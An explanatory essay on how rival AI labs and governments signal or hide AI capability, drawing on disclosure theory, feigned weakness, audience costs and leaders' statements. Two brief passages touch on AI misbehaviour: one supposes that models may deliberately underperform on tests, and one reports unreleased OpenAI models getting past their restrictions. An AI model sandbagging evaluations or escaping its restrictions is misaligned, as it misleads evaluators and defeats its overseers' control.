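Chinese commentators made the opposite accusation. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, the state-owned Global Times described a "silent AI Cold War" meant to hold back Chinese AI. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering". In August, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had argued that nobody would believe American efforts to restrain other countries' AI were sincere until American companies faced real scrutiny at home.

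Americans and Chinese commentators thus each heard a warning that would help the other country, because heeding it would mean slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The companies have added to the distrust by spending years warning about AI while building an enormous business from it.

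The CCTV-linked commentary was hostile, but it contains a reasonable test. A warning is more believable if the country or company issuing it accepts the limits it wants for others, including scrutiny by outside evaluators in its own laboratories.

Similar suspicion arose in 1982, when President Reagan alleged that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council did fund some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said Soviet agents had had "no significant influence" on the freeze movement. A foreign government may therefore welcome or even help spread a warning without having caused it.

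### A model of early warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this distrust mathematically. It assumes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. The labs care about their position in the race, and each suspects that the other may exaggerate the risk.

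In the paper's model, labs that fear losing their position require too high a level of risk before they act, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed.

Suppose two labs would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. A safety project at one lab halves the chance of catastrophe, and projects at both remove it. A lab that acts alone loses 10 by falling behind, but if both act, each loses only 2. At a 10 percent risk, a lab acting alone would save 5 on average and lose 10, so it does nothing. If both acted, each would save 10 on average and lose 2. Neither lab will act alone until the risk passes 20 percent, although both would gain from acting together at any risk above 2 percent.

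A believable warning could bring them together, but the paper also shows that selective disclosure undermines trust in shared evidence. Suppose a safety test raises an alarm 50 percent of the time if a model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is not. An alarm from a single test has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the lab may have run ten such tests and disclosed only an alarming result, it would have had an alarm to disclose 99.9 percent of the time with a dangerous model and 65 percent of the time with a safe one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Even if the lab ran only one test and reported it honestly, a rival that cannot tell how many tests were run will give the alarm the same reduced weight.

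The model leaves out governments, investors and the press. Including them would probably make the distrust worse. Warning that an AI model is dangerous also advertises it as powerful, so a lab seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate even if its rival ignores the warning.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. OpenAI was in that position by May 2026, because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's original result on AISI's simulated attack. Chinese developers had more reason for doubt, because no open-weight model had matched either system by July. Anthropic could have shown them exactly what Mythos had found, but the details needed to verify an unpatched flaw are also enough to exploit it.

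## What can be inferred from silence or a modest claim?

A developer that announces a dangerous model and refuses to sell it has at least told others that the model exists. But many developers and governments say nothing about their best systems, or say they are behind.

If an AI model passes a sound test, it has at least the ability that the test requires. If it fails, it may still have that ability, because models can do worse on tests than they are capable of, just as a chess grandmaster can lose to a poor player on purpose. A developer's poor results therefore don't establish an upper limit on its capability.

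In the earlier example of an outside test, 80 percent of capable developers would take it and pass, and so would 5 percent of incapable ones. That leaves 20 percent of capable developers and 95 percent of incapable ones without a pass. The absence of a pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 divided by 95, or about 0.21, and an analyst who initially thought there was a 25 percent chance that the developer was capable should lower that to about 7 percent. But this assumes that capable developers want others to know they are capable. If 90 percent of them would avoid the test or deliberately fail it, the ratio is 90 divided by 95, and the estimate falls only from 25 percent to 24.

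### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller with good evidence should reveal it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can keep quiet about his product but can't lie about it, perhaps because customers can check his claims.

Suppose five developers have models that would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a test that outsiders can verify. Each wants to look as strong as possible, and publishing a score is free. If all five stay silent, observers can only assume that each one scores the average, 50. The developer with 90 therefore publishes. The average of the remaining four is 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. The average is now 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the weakest developer stays silent, and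 observers know that its score is 10.

In Milgrom's model, if communication is free and the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this *unraveling*.

People are less suspicious of silence than theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. In theory, they should have disclosed everything except perhaps the very worst news, but they revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback. A developer with a disappointing model may therefore gain by saying nothing, even when a careful observer would infer why.

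### When strong developers stay silent too

Unraveling stops early if developers lose too much by disclosing. Suppose each of the five developers loses the equivalent of 25 points by publishing a score, in staff time and in secrets given away. The developers with scores of 90 and 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would be left with 25 if it published, but observers would credit it with 30 if it stayed silent along with the two weaker ones. So it stays silent, and observers underestimate it by 20 points.

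Silence is also less informative if the developer may have no evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem for company managers whose shareholders don't know whether they have any private news. Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of having tested its model, and observers can't tell which have. Those that have tested and scored 50 or more publish their scores. A silent developer may have scored below 50 or not tested, so observers should estimate its model's score at about 41, instead of the 10 they would have inferred before.

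In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model both obstacles in the stock market and find that managers disclose only news that is good enough. However, neither obstacle makes anyone want to look weak, and in both cases the developers who stay silent are still weaker than average. The inference from silence to weakness fails when a strong developer or state gains by being underestimated, as Japan did in 1904.

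### China in Korea, 1950

In late September 1950 the American government had to decide whether to send its forces across the 38th parallel into North Korea. China threatened to intervene, but the Americans saw few signs that it was serious. China had not moved many troops into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had even said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel so long as the Americans did not.

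By late November, American commanders believed their force of more than 440,000 UN troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. The soldiers hid during the day, and officers could shoot any man who moved when aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, but the Chinese defeated it.

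China hid the army that might have deterred the Americans, which is puzzling if it wanted to keep them out. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state in a crisis wants two incompatible things. It wants its rival to know it is strong, so that the rival will make concessions, but if war comes anyway, it wants the rival to have thought it weak and failed to prepare.

Suppose two states dispute $100, and war costs each of them $10. One state makes a demand, which its rival can accept or fight. If that state is strong, it wins 90 percent of wars against an unprepared rival and 60 percent against a prepared one. If it is weak, it wins 15 or 10 percent. Preparing costs the rival another $10, which is worth paying only against a strong opponent. The rival therefore prepares after a bold demand, which only a strong state would make, but not after a modest one. One equilibrium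 of Slantchev's model then looks like this:

| | Bold demand ($80) | Modest demand ($40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival fights | 80% | 40% |
| Value of that war to a strong state | $50 | $80 |
| Strong state's average result | $56 | $56 |
| Value of that war to a weak state | $0 | $5 |
| Weak state's average result | $16 | $26 |

The weak state always makes the modest demand. The strong state does equally well with either demand, so it can sometimes pretend to be weak. If the rival at first thinks strength and weakness equally likely, the strong state makes the modest demand a quarter of the time. A modest demand then lowers the rival's estimate that the state is strong from 50 percent to 20 percent. The rival now expects war to be worth $60, the same amount it would keep by accepting, so it sometimes fights.

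Slantchev finds that a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise would help it more, because a rival with more to lose from surprise will prepare on weaker suspicion. He also points out that a state that has misled its rival can't learn much from the rival's confidence, which may only mean that the deception worked.

Historians disagree about China's motives. Some think its warnings were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted to fight. Slantchev rejects both views but concedes that war may already have been unavoidable by November. Even so, the episode shows that an observer can go badly wrong by treating a missing signal as proof of weakness.

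### Deterrence by doubt

A weak state can also gain by keeping others uncertain. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may have built advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. A big country then decides whether to attack. It may be a hawk that would always attack, a dove that never would, or an opportunist that would attack only if it thought the small country was probably unarmed.

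Suppose the small country faces a hawk with 20 percent probability, a dove with 20 percent and an opportunist with 60 percent. It loses 100 if attacked while unarmed and 80 if attacked while armed. If inspectors reveal everything, the chance of attack is 80 percent for an unarmed country and only 20 percent for an armed one. Weapons therefore cut its expected loss from 80 to 16, so it will build them if they cost less than 64.

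If no inspectors come, the big country can't tell whether the small country is armed, so the chance of attack is the same either way. If that chance is 40 percent, weapons cut the expected loss only from 40 to 32. At a cost of 8, the small country is indifferent between building and not building. It can therefore build some of the time, which is enough to leave the opportunist unsure whether it is armed.

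Ambiguity can thus reduce the spread of weapons, and in some cases both countries prefer it to inspections. But under ambiguity an opportunist will sometimes attack an armed country by mistake, or leave an unarmed one alone. The conclusion also depends on weapons being fairly expensive. If they are cheap enough, the small country builds them whether or not inspectors come.

Unraveling would normally lead an armed country to reveal its weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's model it does not, because a big country also worries that the armed country's leader may be reckless enough to share them with terrorists. If revealing the weapons makes him look reckless, even a country with a working deterrent may prefer to keep quiet. They suggest that Israel stays ambiguous about its nuclear weapons partly to avoid sanctions and an arms race.

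### What investigators found in Iraq

Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq as their example of an unarmed country. They write that Saddam Hussein seems to have chosen ambiguity both in the early 1990s, when he had chemical or biological weapons, and in the late 1990s, when he did not. They cite research reporting that when he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

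After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its final report, published in 2004, concluded that in 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme. The team found some old chemical shells but no militarily significant stockpile. It judged that Saddam wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran. Some of these findings, though not the absence of stockpiles, rely on the word of prisoners, who had reasons to distort their answers.

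Iraq fits the theory only in part. In December 2002, after letting inspectors back in, it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages that truthfully denied having banned weapons. Few in Washington believed the denial, because Iraq had lied to inspectors before and had secretly destroyed weapons without keeping records that could prove it.

The model has only one potential attacker, whereas Iraq was trying to worry Iran and satisfy the United States at the same time. Iran might have refrained from attacking anyway, and greater openness might not have prevented the US attack if American leaders had already decided on war.

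Analysts were wrong to treat Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as strong evidence that it had weapons. Suppose a government with such weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If a government without them would do so 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9. But if a government without them would obstruct inspectors 60 percent of the time because it feared its neighbour, the ratio is only 1.5.

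### Models that nobody outside has seen

AI developers always know about their newest models before outsiders do. Staff may use a model for months while the company improves it, tests it and finds enough chips to serve customers. Sometimes the company announces a model's results before releasing it. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and that it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not yet released.

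Outsiders also learn about internal models when something goes wrong. In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced that unreleased models had got past their restrictions, which revealed to rivals that those models existed. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident, so such an announcement is good evidence that the model exists, though it may reveal little about how capable the model is.

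These delays affect any estimate of who is ahead. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an American company releases one of equal capability. If the American company used its model internally for four months before release and the Chinese company used its own for one, the real gap is nine months. If those intervals are swapped, the gap is three months. Outsiders seldom know either interval, so even a precisely measured lag between releases may be only a rough guide to the lag between the best models that exist.

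A developer may have several reasons to say nothing about a new model. Rivals can distil a model once it is on sale, and even from an announcement they can learn which problems are now worth attempting. Regulators may restrict a model that seems dangerous. A military laboratory that has found a way into foreign networks would lose the advantage of surprise by revealing it, as the Chinese army would have in Korea in 1950.

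Companies also have strong reasons to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in 2026, and investors reward good results. If either had a model that was much better at mathematics or programming, it would probably have said so before long, so its silence would be some evidence that it had no such model. Its silence about offensive cyber operations would be much weaker evidence, because a government customer might insist on secrecy, or the company might not have tested what the model can do. A military laboratory's silence on that subject would be almost no evidence at all.

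Modest claims also need scrutiny, because a Chinese company that fears American sanctions might want to look less threatening than it is. But DeepSeek also wants customers, and its own estimate of V4's lag in April 2026 was three to six months, shorter than CAISI's estimate of about eight. There is therefore no sign that DeepSeek was understating what V4 could do, though it may have had something better that it did not mention.

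Slantchev observes that armies are usually easier to see than the will to use them. With AI, a state can hide the capability as well. A government that can't tell whether a rival is hiding a powerful cyber model can still repair its own networks. In Slantchev's model, a strong state has less reason to feign weakness when its opponent can prepare cheaply.

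## What are audience costs, and is there evidence for them?

An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then backing down. It is the standard example of tied hands. Even a state whose strength nobody doubts has to convince a rival that it would use that strength. A bare assurance is cheap talk, but a leader can make it more credible by giving it in public, where people will think less of her if she doesn't follow through.

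### How a threat can bind a leader

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) built the model that most later research starts from. As a simple example, suppose a president values fighting for a disputed island at −5 and letting it go at 0. A rival country would gain 4 by taking the island unopposed and lose 6 in a war. The rival knows she would rather let the island go than fight, so it takes the island.

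Now suppose she first promises on television to fight for the island, and would lose 8 in political support by breaking that promise. If the rival lands troops, she can fight and lose 5 or back down and lose 8, so she will fight. The rival therefore expects to lose 6 if it lands troops, so it stays at home and she loses nothing. If she would lose only 3 by breaking the promise, she would still back down, and the rival would have no reason to believe her.

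In Fearon's model, unlike in this example, the rival doesn't know how much the president dislikes war, and the audience cost of backing down rises for as long as the public confrontation lasts. Suppose it rises by 2 a week. A president who values fighting at −5 will prefer fighting to backing down from the third week, when the audience cost reaches 6. One who values fighting at −15 won't prefer to fight until the eighth week, so she does better to back down early, while the audience cost is low, unless she expects the rival to give way. The longer a president holds out, the more reason the rival has to think she is willing to fight.

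The same mechanism can cause a war. If the rival's leader has also promised his public the island and would lose 8 by giving it up, he will prefer a war in which he loses 6. The two leaders then fight over an island that either would have given up before speaking in public.

Audience costs arise only if people at home notice that the president backed down, care about it and can punish her. If there is an even chance that nobody notices, she expects to lose only 4 by backing down, and she won't fight. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the mechanism therefore needs a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models how citizens might learn whether a policy was good, either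 from the leader and the opposition, who both have political motives, or from the media, which make mistakes and may be biased.

The rival also has to know how much the president would lose by backing down. If it thinks she would lose 3 when she would actually lose 8, it will land troops and start a war that neither side wanted.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, usually a democracy, should be less likely to back down. Survey experiments on voters support his theory much better than the records of past crises do.

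### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked a representative sample of about 1,100 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so any difference between the groups' opinions had to come from the threat.

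Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down. It appeared throughout the population, and especially among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

Tomz found the 16-point drop by comparing backing down with staying out, but a president who has already made a threat can no longer stay out. She has to choose between backing down and fighting. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political penalty for going to war. If a war would lower the president's approval by 25 points, the prospect of losing 16 won't make her fight.

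Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, included a case in which the president made the threat and carried it out. This let them separate two reasons people might punish a president: breaking her word (inconsistency) and threatening force in the first place (belligerence).

In Kertzer and Brutger's experiment, Americans rated a president who threatened and fought 0.56 points lower on a seven-point scale than one who stayed out. They rated a president who threatened and backed down another 0.80 points lower. Belligerence therefore accounted for about 41 percent of the total 1.36-point drop. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

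### The same experiment in seven democracies

In early 2023 a team of political scientists repeated this experiment in seven democracies, with about 3,000 attentive participants in each. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States* reports the study, and its supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, gives the detailed results. The first two columns of figures below show how many points higher or lower the leader was rated than for staying out. The last column shows how much higher a leader who had made the threat was rated for fighting than for backing down.

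| Country | Threatened and fought | Threatened and backed down | Advantage of fighting after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.87 | 0.79 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.91 | 0.42 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.29 | 0.82 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.75 | 0.20 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.65 | 0.73 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −0.52 | 1.96 |
| United States | +0.38 | −0.64 | 1.02 |
| All seven | +0.19 | −0.66 | 0.85 |

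Voters in all seven countries punished the leader who backed down, so the effect is not limited to Americans. But the average penalty was 0.66 points, about half the 1.36 points in the earlier American experiment.

The penalty for inconsistency held up well, at 0.85 points compared with 0.80 in the earlier experiment, but the penalty for belligerence did not. Israelis and Germans rated a leader lower for fighting, while Indians, Nigerians and Americans rated one higher. The American result had reversed since then, and the researchers suggest that US involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made fighting an invader more popular. Responses also varied with general attitudes to force. The most dovish participants preferred a leader who stayed out to one who fought, and the most hawkish preferred the reverse.

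These differences affect how much a rival should learn from a threat. A German leader who fights loses half a point compared with staying out. After a threat, fighting leaves her 0.42 points better off than backing down, so the threat has reversed her political incentive. A Nigerian leader gains 1.44 points by fighting anyway, so a threat adds much less to what a rival could have worked out from public opinion. (This assumes that voters would react in the same way to a leader who fought without threatening first.)

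These figures don't include the lives, money or territory a leader might lose in a real war. They show that making a threat gives her a political reason to fight, but not that this reason would outweigh those losses.

### What are voters punishing?

Tomz found preliminary evidence that voters punish empty threats because they care about the reputation of their country or leader. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions this explanation, because people who read that a president made a threat and dropped it may conclude that she is incompetent, whatever they think about the country's honour.

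Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants were told whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When participants expected success, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so the extra penalty for threatening to intervene and then backing down was smaller. The size of the audience cost measured in a survey therefore depends partly on what participants assume about a war when the survey gives few details about it.

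A rival may not care why voters would punish the president, since she loses 8 either way. But the reason affects how easily she can avoid the punishment. Voters who care about competence may forgive a president who can show that circumstances have changed, while those who care about the country's word may punish any retreat.

Promises to stay out of a war may bind leaders less than threats to enter one. In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues reported that Americans punished a president for breaking either kind of commitment, but more severely for abandoning a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. Participants again punished the president who abandoned a threat, but they supported a president who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. If that result holds, a rival should give less weight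 to a public promise of restraint than to a public threat.

### Why are real cases so hard to find?

If audience costs matter in real crises, leaders should sometimes make clear public threats to bind themselves, and their opponents should take notice. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for such cases among crises since 1945 in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011) and found hardly any. Leaders usually thought it unwise to commit themselves so clearly. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words. People who cared about national honour did so whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not reason about democratic threats as the theory predicts. Audience costs seemed to play a secondary part in a few cases, but in those cases the public had been hawkish before the leader said anything.

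In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

A later case fits much of this criticism. In August 2012 President Obama said that if Syria's government used chemical weapons it would cross a "red line" and change his calculus. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama proposed air strikes but asked Congress to vote first, and polls found more Americans against the strikes than for them. He then accepted a Russian-backed plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons. Critics said he had damaged American credibility, but his original threat had not specified a response, and much of the public preferred backing down to carrying out the strikes.

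The evidence that democracies make more credible threats is also weaker than it once seemed. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that earlier studies often counted a state as successful if its opponent did not respond with military action, even though many of the incidents in their data involved no threat at all. If a patrol boat seized a foreign fishing vessel and the other government did nothing, that would count as a success for the first state. Downes and Sechser instead examined 210 explicit demands backed by threats of force from 1918 to 2001, and found that democracies were no more likely than other states to get what they demanded.

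Their threats may have been credible despite that result, because an opponent can believe a threat and still prefer war to giving up what the democracy wants.

### Would we see the punishment if it worked?

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid making threats they expect to abandon, so the more a leader would lose by backing down, the less often anyone will see her do it. Kenneth Schultz explained this problem in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001).

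Suppose 50 leaders would each lose 20 by abandoning a threat, and another 50 would each lose 2. Leaders in the first group are careful, and only one of them has to back down, compared with ten in the second group. A historian who studies those eleven retreats will find an average loss of about 3.6, although the average would be 11 if all 100 leaders backed down.

This is a good answer to the claim that audience costs must be small because voters rarely punish leaders for empty threats. It is a weaker answer to Snyder and Borghard, who also found that leaders seldom made clear commitments and that their opponents seldom paid attention to domestic politics in the way the theory requires. Leaders who intend to fight have no reason to avoid clear threats, so historians should have found more clear threats than they have.

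Another approach is to estimate the hidden costs from how states behave, as *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* does by fitting a model of crisis bargaining to data on past disputes. It finds that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it can count on standing firm in them. But higher costs also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and the model predicts more peace overall if audience costs were higher everywhere. These estimates depend on states behaving roughly as the model assumes, which is part of what Snyder and Borghard dispute.

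The experiments make it hard to deny that voters dislike empty threats. The historical evidence suggests that this dislike seldom decides a crisis.

### Leaders who do not face elections

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that officials, generals or party leaders can act as a dictator's audience, in place of voters, if they have reasons to punish him and can coordinate to do it. Foreign governments must also be able to see that he might be punished. Elites may be able to remove a leader in a regime with a strong ruling party, but they may be too frightened or divided to act where he personally controls appointments and the security services.

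The Soviet Union was such a regime. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two years after he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. His handling of Cuba was among their complaints, but they also blamed him for poor harvests and erratic leadership, so nobody can say how much the retreat contributed to his removal. American leaders also knew little about Kremlin politics, and a penalty can't make a threat more believable to outsiders who can't see it.

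Weeks found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs. But her evidence came from the kind of dispute data that Downes and Sechser later criticised. Democracies and autocracies might look alike because both face audience costs, or because the data are a poor measure of whether threats succeed.

Ordinary people can matter in autocracies as well. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), studied how the Chinese government treats nationalist protests against foreign countries. Such protests can turn against the government, and they become harder to stop as they grow. The government therefore takes a risk when it lets them go ahead, and makes it more politically damaging to give in to the foreign country. By preventing protests, it shows that it wants room to compromise.

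In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, the Chinese government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. It prevented protests in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane, and the two countries settled the matter within weeks. American officials could see whether the government allowed protests, but they still had to judge how much danger the 1999 protests posed to a government that had many police.

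A leader may also be able to reduce public disapproval of a retreat after the crisis has begun. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested this in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), a survey experiment in China about an imagined crisis with Japan over disputed islands. Participants were more accepting of a retreat if the government justified it by citing China's identity as a peaceful nation, the economic cost of war or mediation by the United Nations. They were less accepting of a retreat under American military threats. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise their leaders in a survey, so the differences between justifications are more informative than the overall level of approval.

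If a good excuse cut the president's penalty in the island example from 8 to 4, she would back down and lose 4 instead of fighting and losing 5. A rival that expected her to find such an excuse would not believe her original threat. But if both leaders had already made promises that would hurt them more to break than fighting would, the same excuse could prevent a war.

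## Do leaders' statements about AI strength carry weight?

Voters can punish a broken threat or promise because they can see that the leader didn't do what she said she would. "We lead the world in AI" is a claim of fact. It may turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't commit her to any action she could back down from.

A leader can lose support over a false claim only if the claim is specific enough for evidence to disprove it, someone can check it while she is in office, and the people who could remove her care that it was false.

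Suppose a boast gains a president 3 units of support, and she would lose 8 if voters learned it was false and cared. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone disproves it in time, and a 50 percent chance that voters then care, she expects to lose 2 (0.5 × 0.5 × 8). This is less than she gains, so the boast helps her even if she knows it is false. If both chances were 90 percent, she would expect to lose about 6.5 and would make the claim only if she believed it. She would expect no such loss from a claim too vague to disprove.

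The third condition often fails even when the first two hold. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. About a month before the 2004 election, the Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no such stockpiles, and Bush won the election. Voters could believe he had made an honest mistake, an excuse that is harder to use for a broken promise.

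Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the same condition during the 2016 presidential campaign, in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). They showed people corrections of misleading claims by Donald Trump about crime and factory jobs. The corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not measurably change what they thought of him. Most voters know less about AI models than about crime or jobs, so a false claim about AI would probably do no more harm to a leader's reputation.

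### Boasts

The most quoted statement by any leader about AI is one Vladimir Putin made to Russian students on 1 September 2017. In RT's translation, he said: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He made no claim about Russia's own AI, though people often cite the remark as a boast or a threat, and he added that a monopoly would be undesirable. The remark showed that he thought AI was important, or wanted people to believe he did. Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019, so his government was in less of a hurry than the remark suggested.

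Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, came closer to a boast on 27 November 2026. ПРАЙМ's *Россия видит интерес США и Китая к совместным проектам в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("Russia sees US and Chinese interest in joint AI projects") reports that he said Russia should develop its own models so that they "remained among the most competitive", which implies that they already are. He named no model or ranking, and in the same remarks said that Russia must not fall behind and should work with foreign partners.

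American boasts are equally hard to disprove. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, Trump said of the AI race that "America is going to win it", without saying what winning would mean or when it would happen. In September 2026 he said America is "leading China, and all others", but did not specify at what or by how much.

On 20 November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American laboratories should "maintain their substantial lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Earlier in the year, CAISI had put the leading Chinese models six to eight months behind. People can disagree about whether that lead is "substantial", so no test result could prove Bessent wrong. A test result could have disproved a more specific claim, such as that America's best model was a year ahead on CAISI's tests.

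Xi Jinping avoided boasting when he opened an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not "a solo performance by any single country". The Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled its powerful Kimi K3 model shortly before the speech, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) suggests that the timing was probably no coincidence. Observers could learn about Chinese capability by testing K3, but not from what Xi said.

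### Targets with dates

A target is a promise, so it is closer to what the theory covers. These are four that governments have announced or hosted:

| Target | Due | Can outsiders check it? | Who would answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017: become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2030 | Hardly, because there is no agreed measure | Xi, if he is still in power |
| China, August 2025: over 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices | 2027 | Partly, but the government decides what counts as uptake | Xi, in the year of the next party congress |
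| Britain, January 2025: at least 20 times as much public computing power for AI research | 2030 | Yes | Whoever wins the election due by August 2029 |
| Stargate, January 2025: OpenAI and its partners invest $500 billion in American data centres | Early 2029 | Largely, from company accounts and satellite photographs | The companies, as Trump's term ends |

The British target is the easiest to check, but the ministers who set it may be out of office when it falls due. Xi is more likely to be in power when his targets do. But the people who could punish him are senior party officials whose careers he largely controls, and Weeks's work suggests that such an audience is a weak check on a leader. When Trump announced Stargate at the White House, he said it would create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately". That promise is specific and falls due within his term, but it is about jobs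 rather than how good American models are.

A statement by Z.ai founder Tang Jie meets the conditions better than any of these. In June 2026 he wrote on X that his company could match Anthropic's Fable model before the first quarter of 2027, according to Geo.tv's *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). He named a model and a date only months away. Z.ai usually publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can test them, and disappointed investors can sell its shares the same day.

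### Threats

Fearon's mechanism applies most directly to threats, but leaders' threats involving AI usually concern a rival's supply of chips or access to markets. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes, which fall mainly on American technology companies, that he would impose "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". Nobody doubted that he could do this, but it was unclear whether he would, so the threat was a signal of resolve and gave no new information about American AI. At the end of that year Britain and France still had such taxes and could still buy the chips, and there was no obvious sign that American voters minded that Trump had not carried out the threat.

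A leader could also threaten to use an AI weapon. Audience costs might make people more likely to believe that she would use it, but they would not show that the weapon works. A president who has promised on television to shut down a rival's power grid has a political reason to try, even if her model can't do it.

### Admissions that suit the speaker

An admission of weakness is less convincing when it helps the speaker's case. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" in AI, singling out advanced chips and basic software. State media published the remarks, so they were not an embarrassing slip. Xi was arguing for self-reliance, and talking about gaps helps justify spending on it.

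Bessent also thinks China is behind on chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the Chinese are "probably many years behind". The two men's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even though they are rivals, because Bessent was defending his government's chip policy and so both had a use for the claim. Huawei's limited output is better evidence of the gap than either man's statement.

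Crediting a rival can be just as convenient. In late June 2026 David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Geo.tv reports that he went on to say "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down." He was arguing against regulation, and a strong Chinese rival helped his case, so he had a reason to praise the model whether or not the claim was true, even though he champions American AI.

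Sacks compared GLM-5.2 only with "currently available" models. At the time, the US government was restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and OpenAI had delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions, which Sacks disliked, therefore helped make his comparison true.

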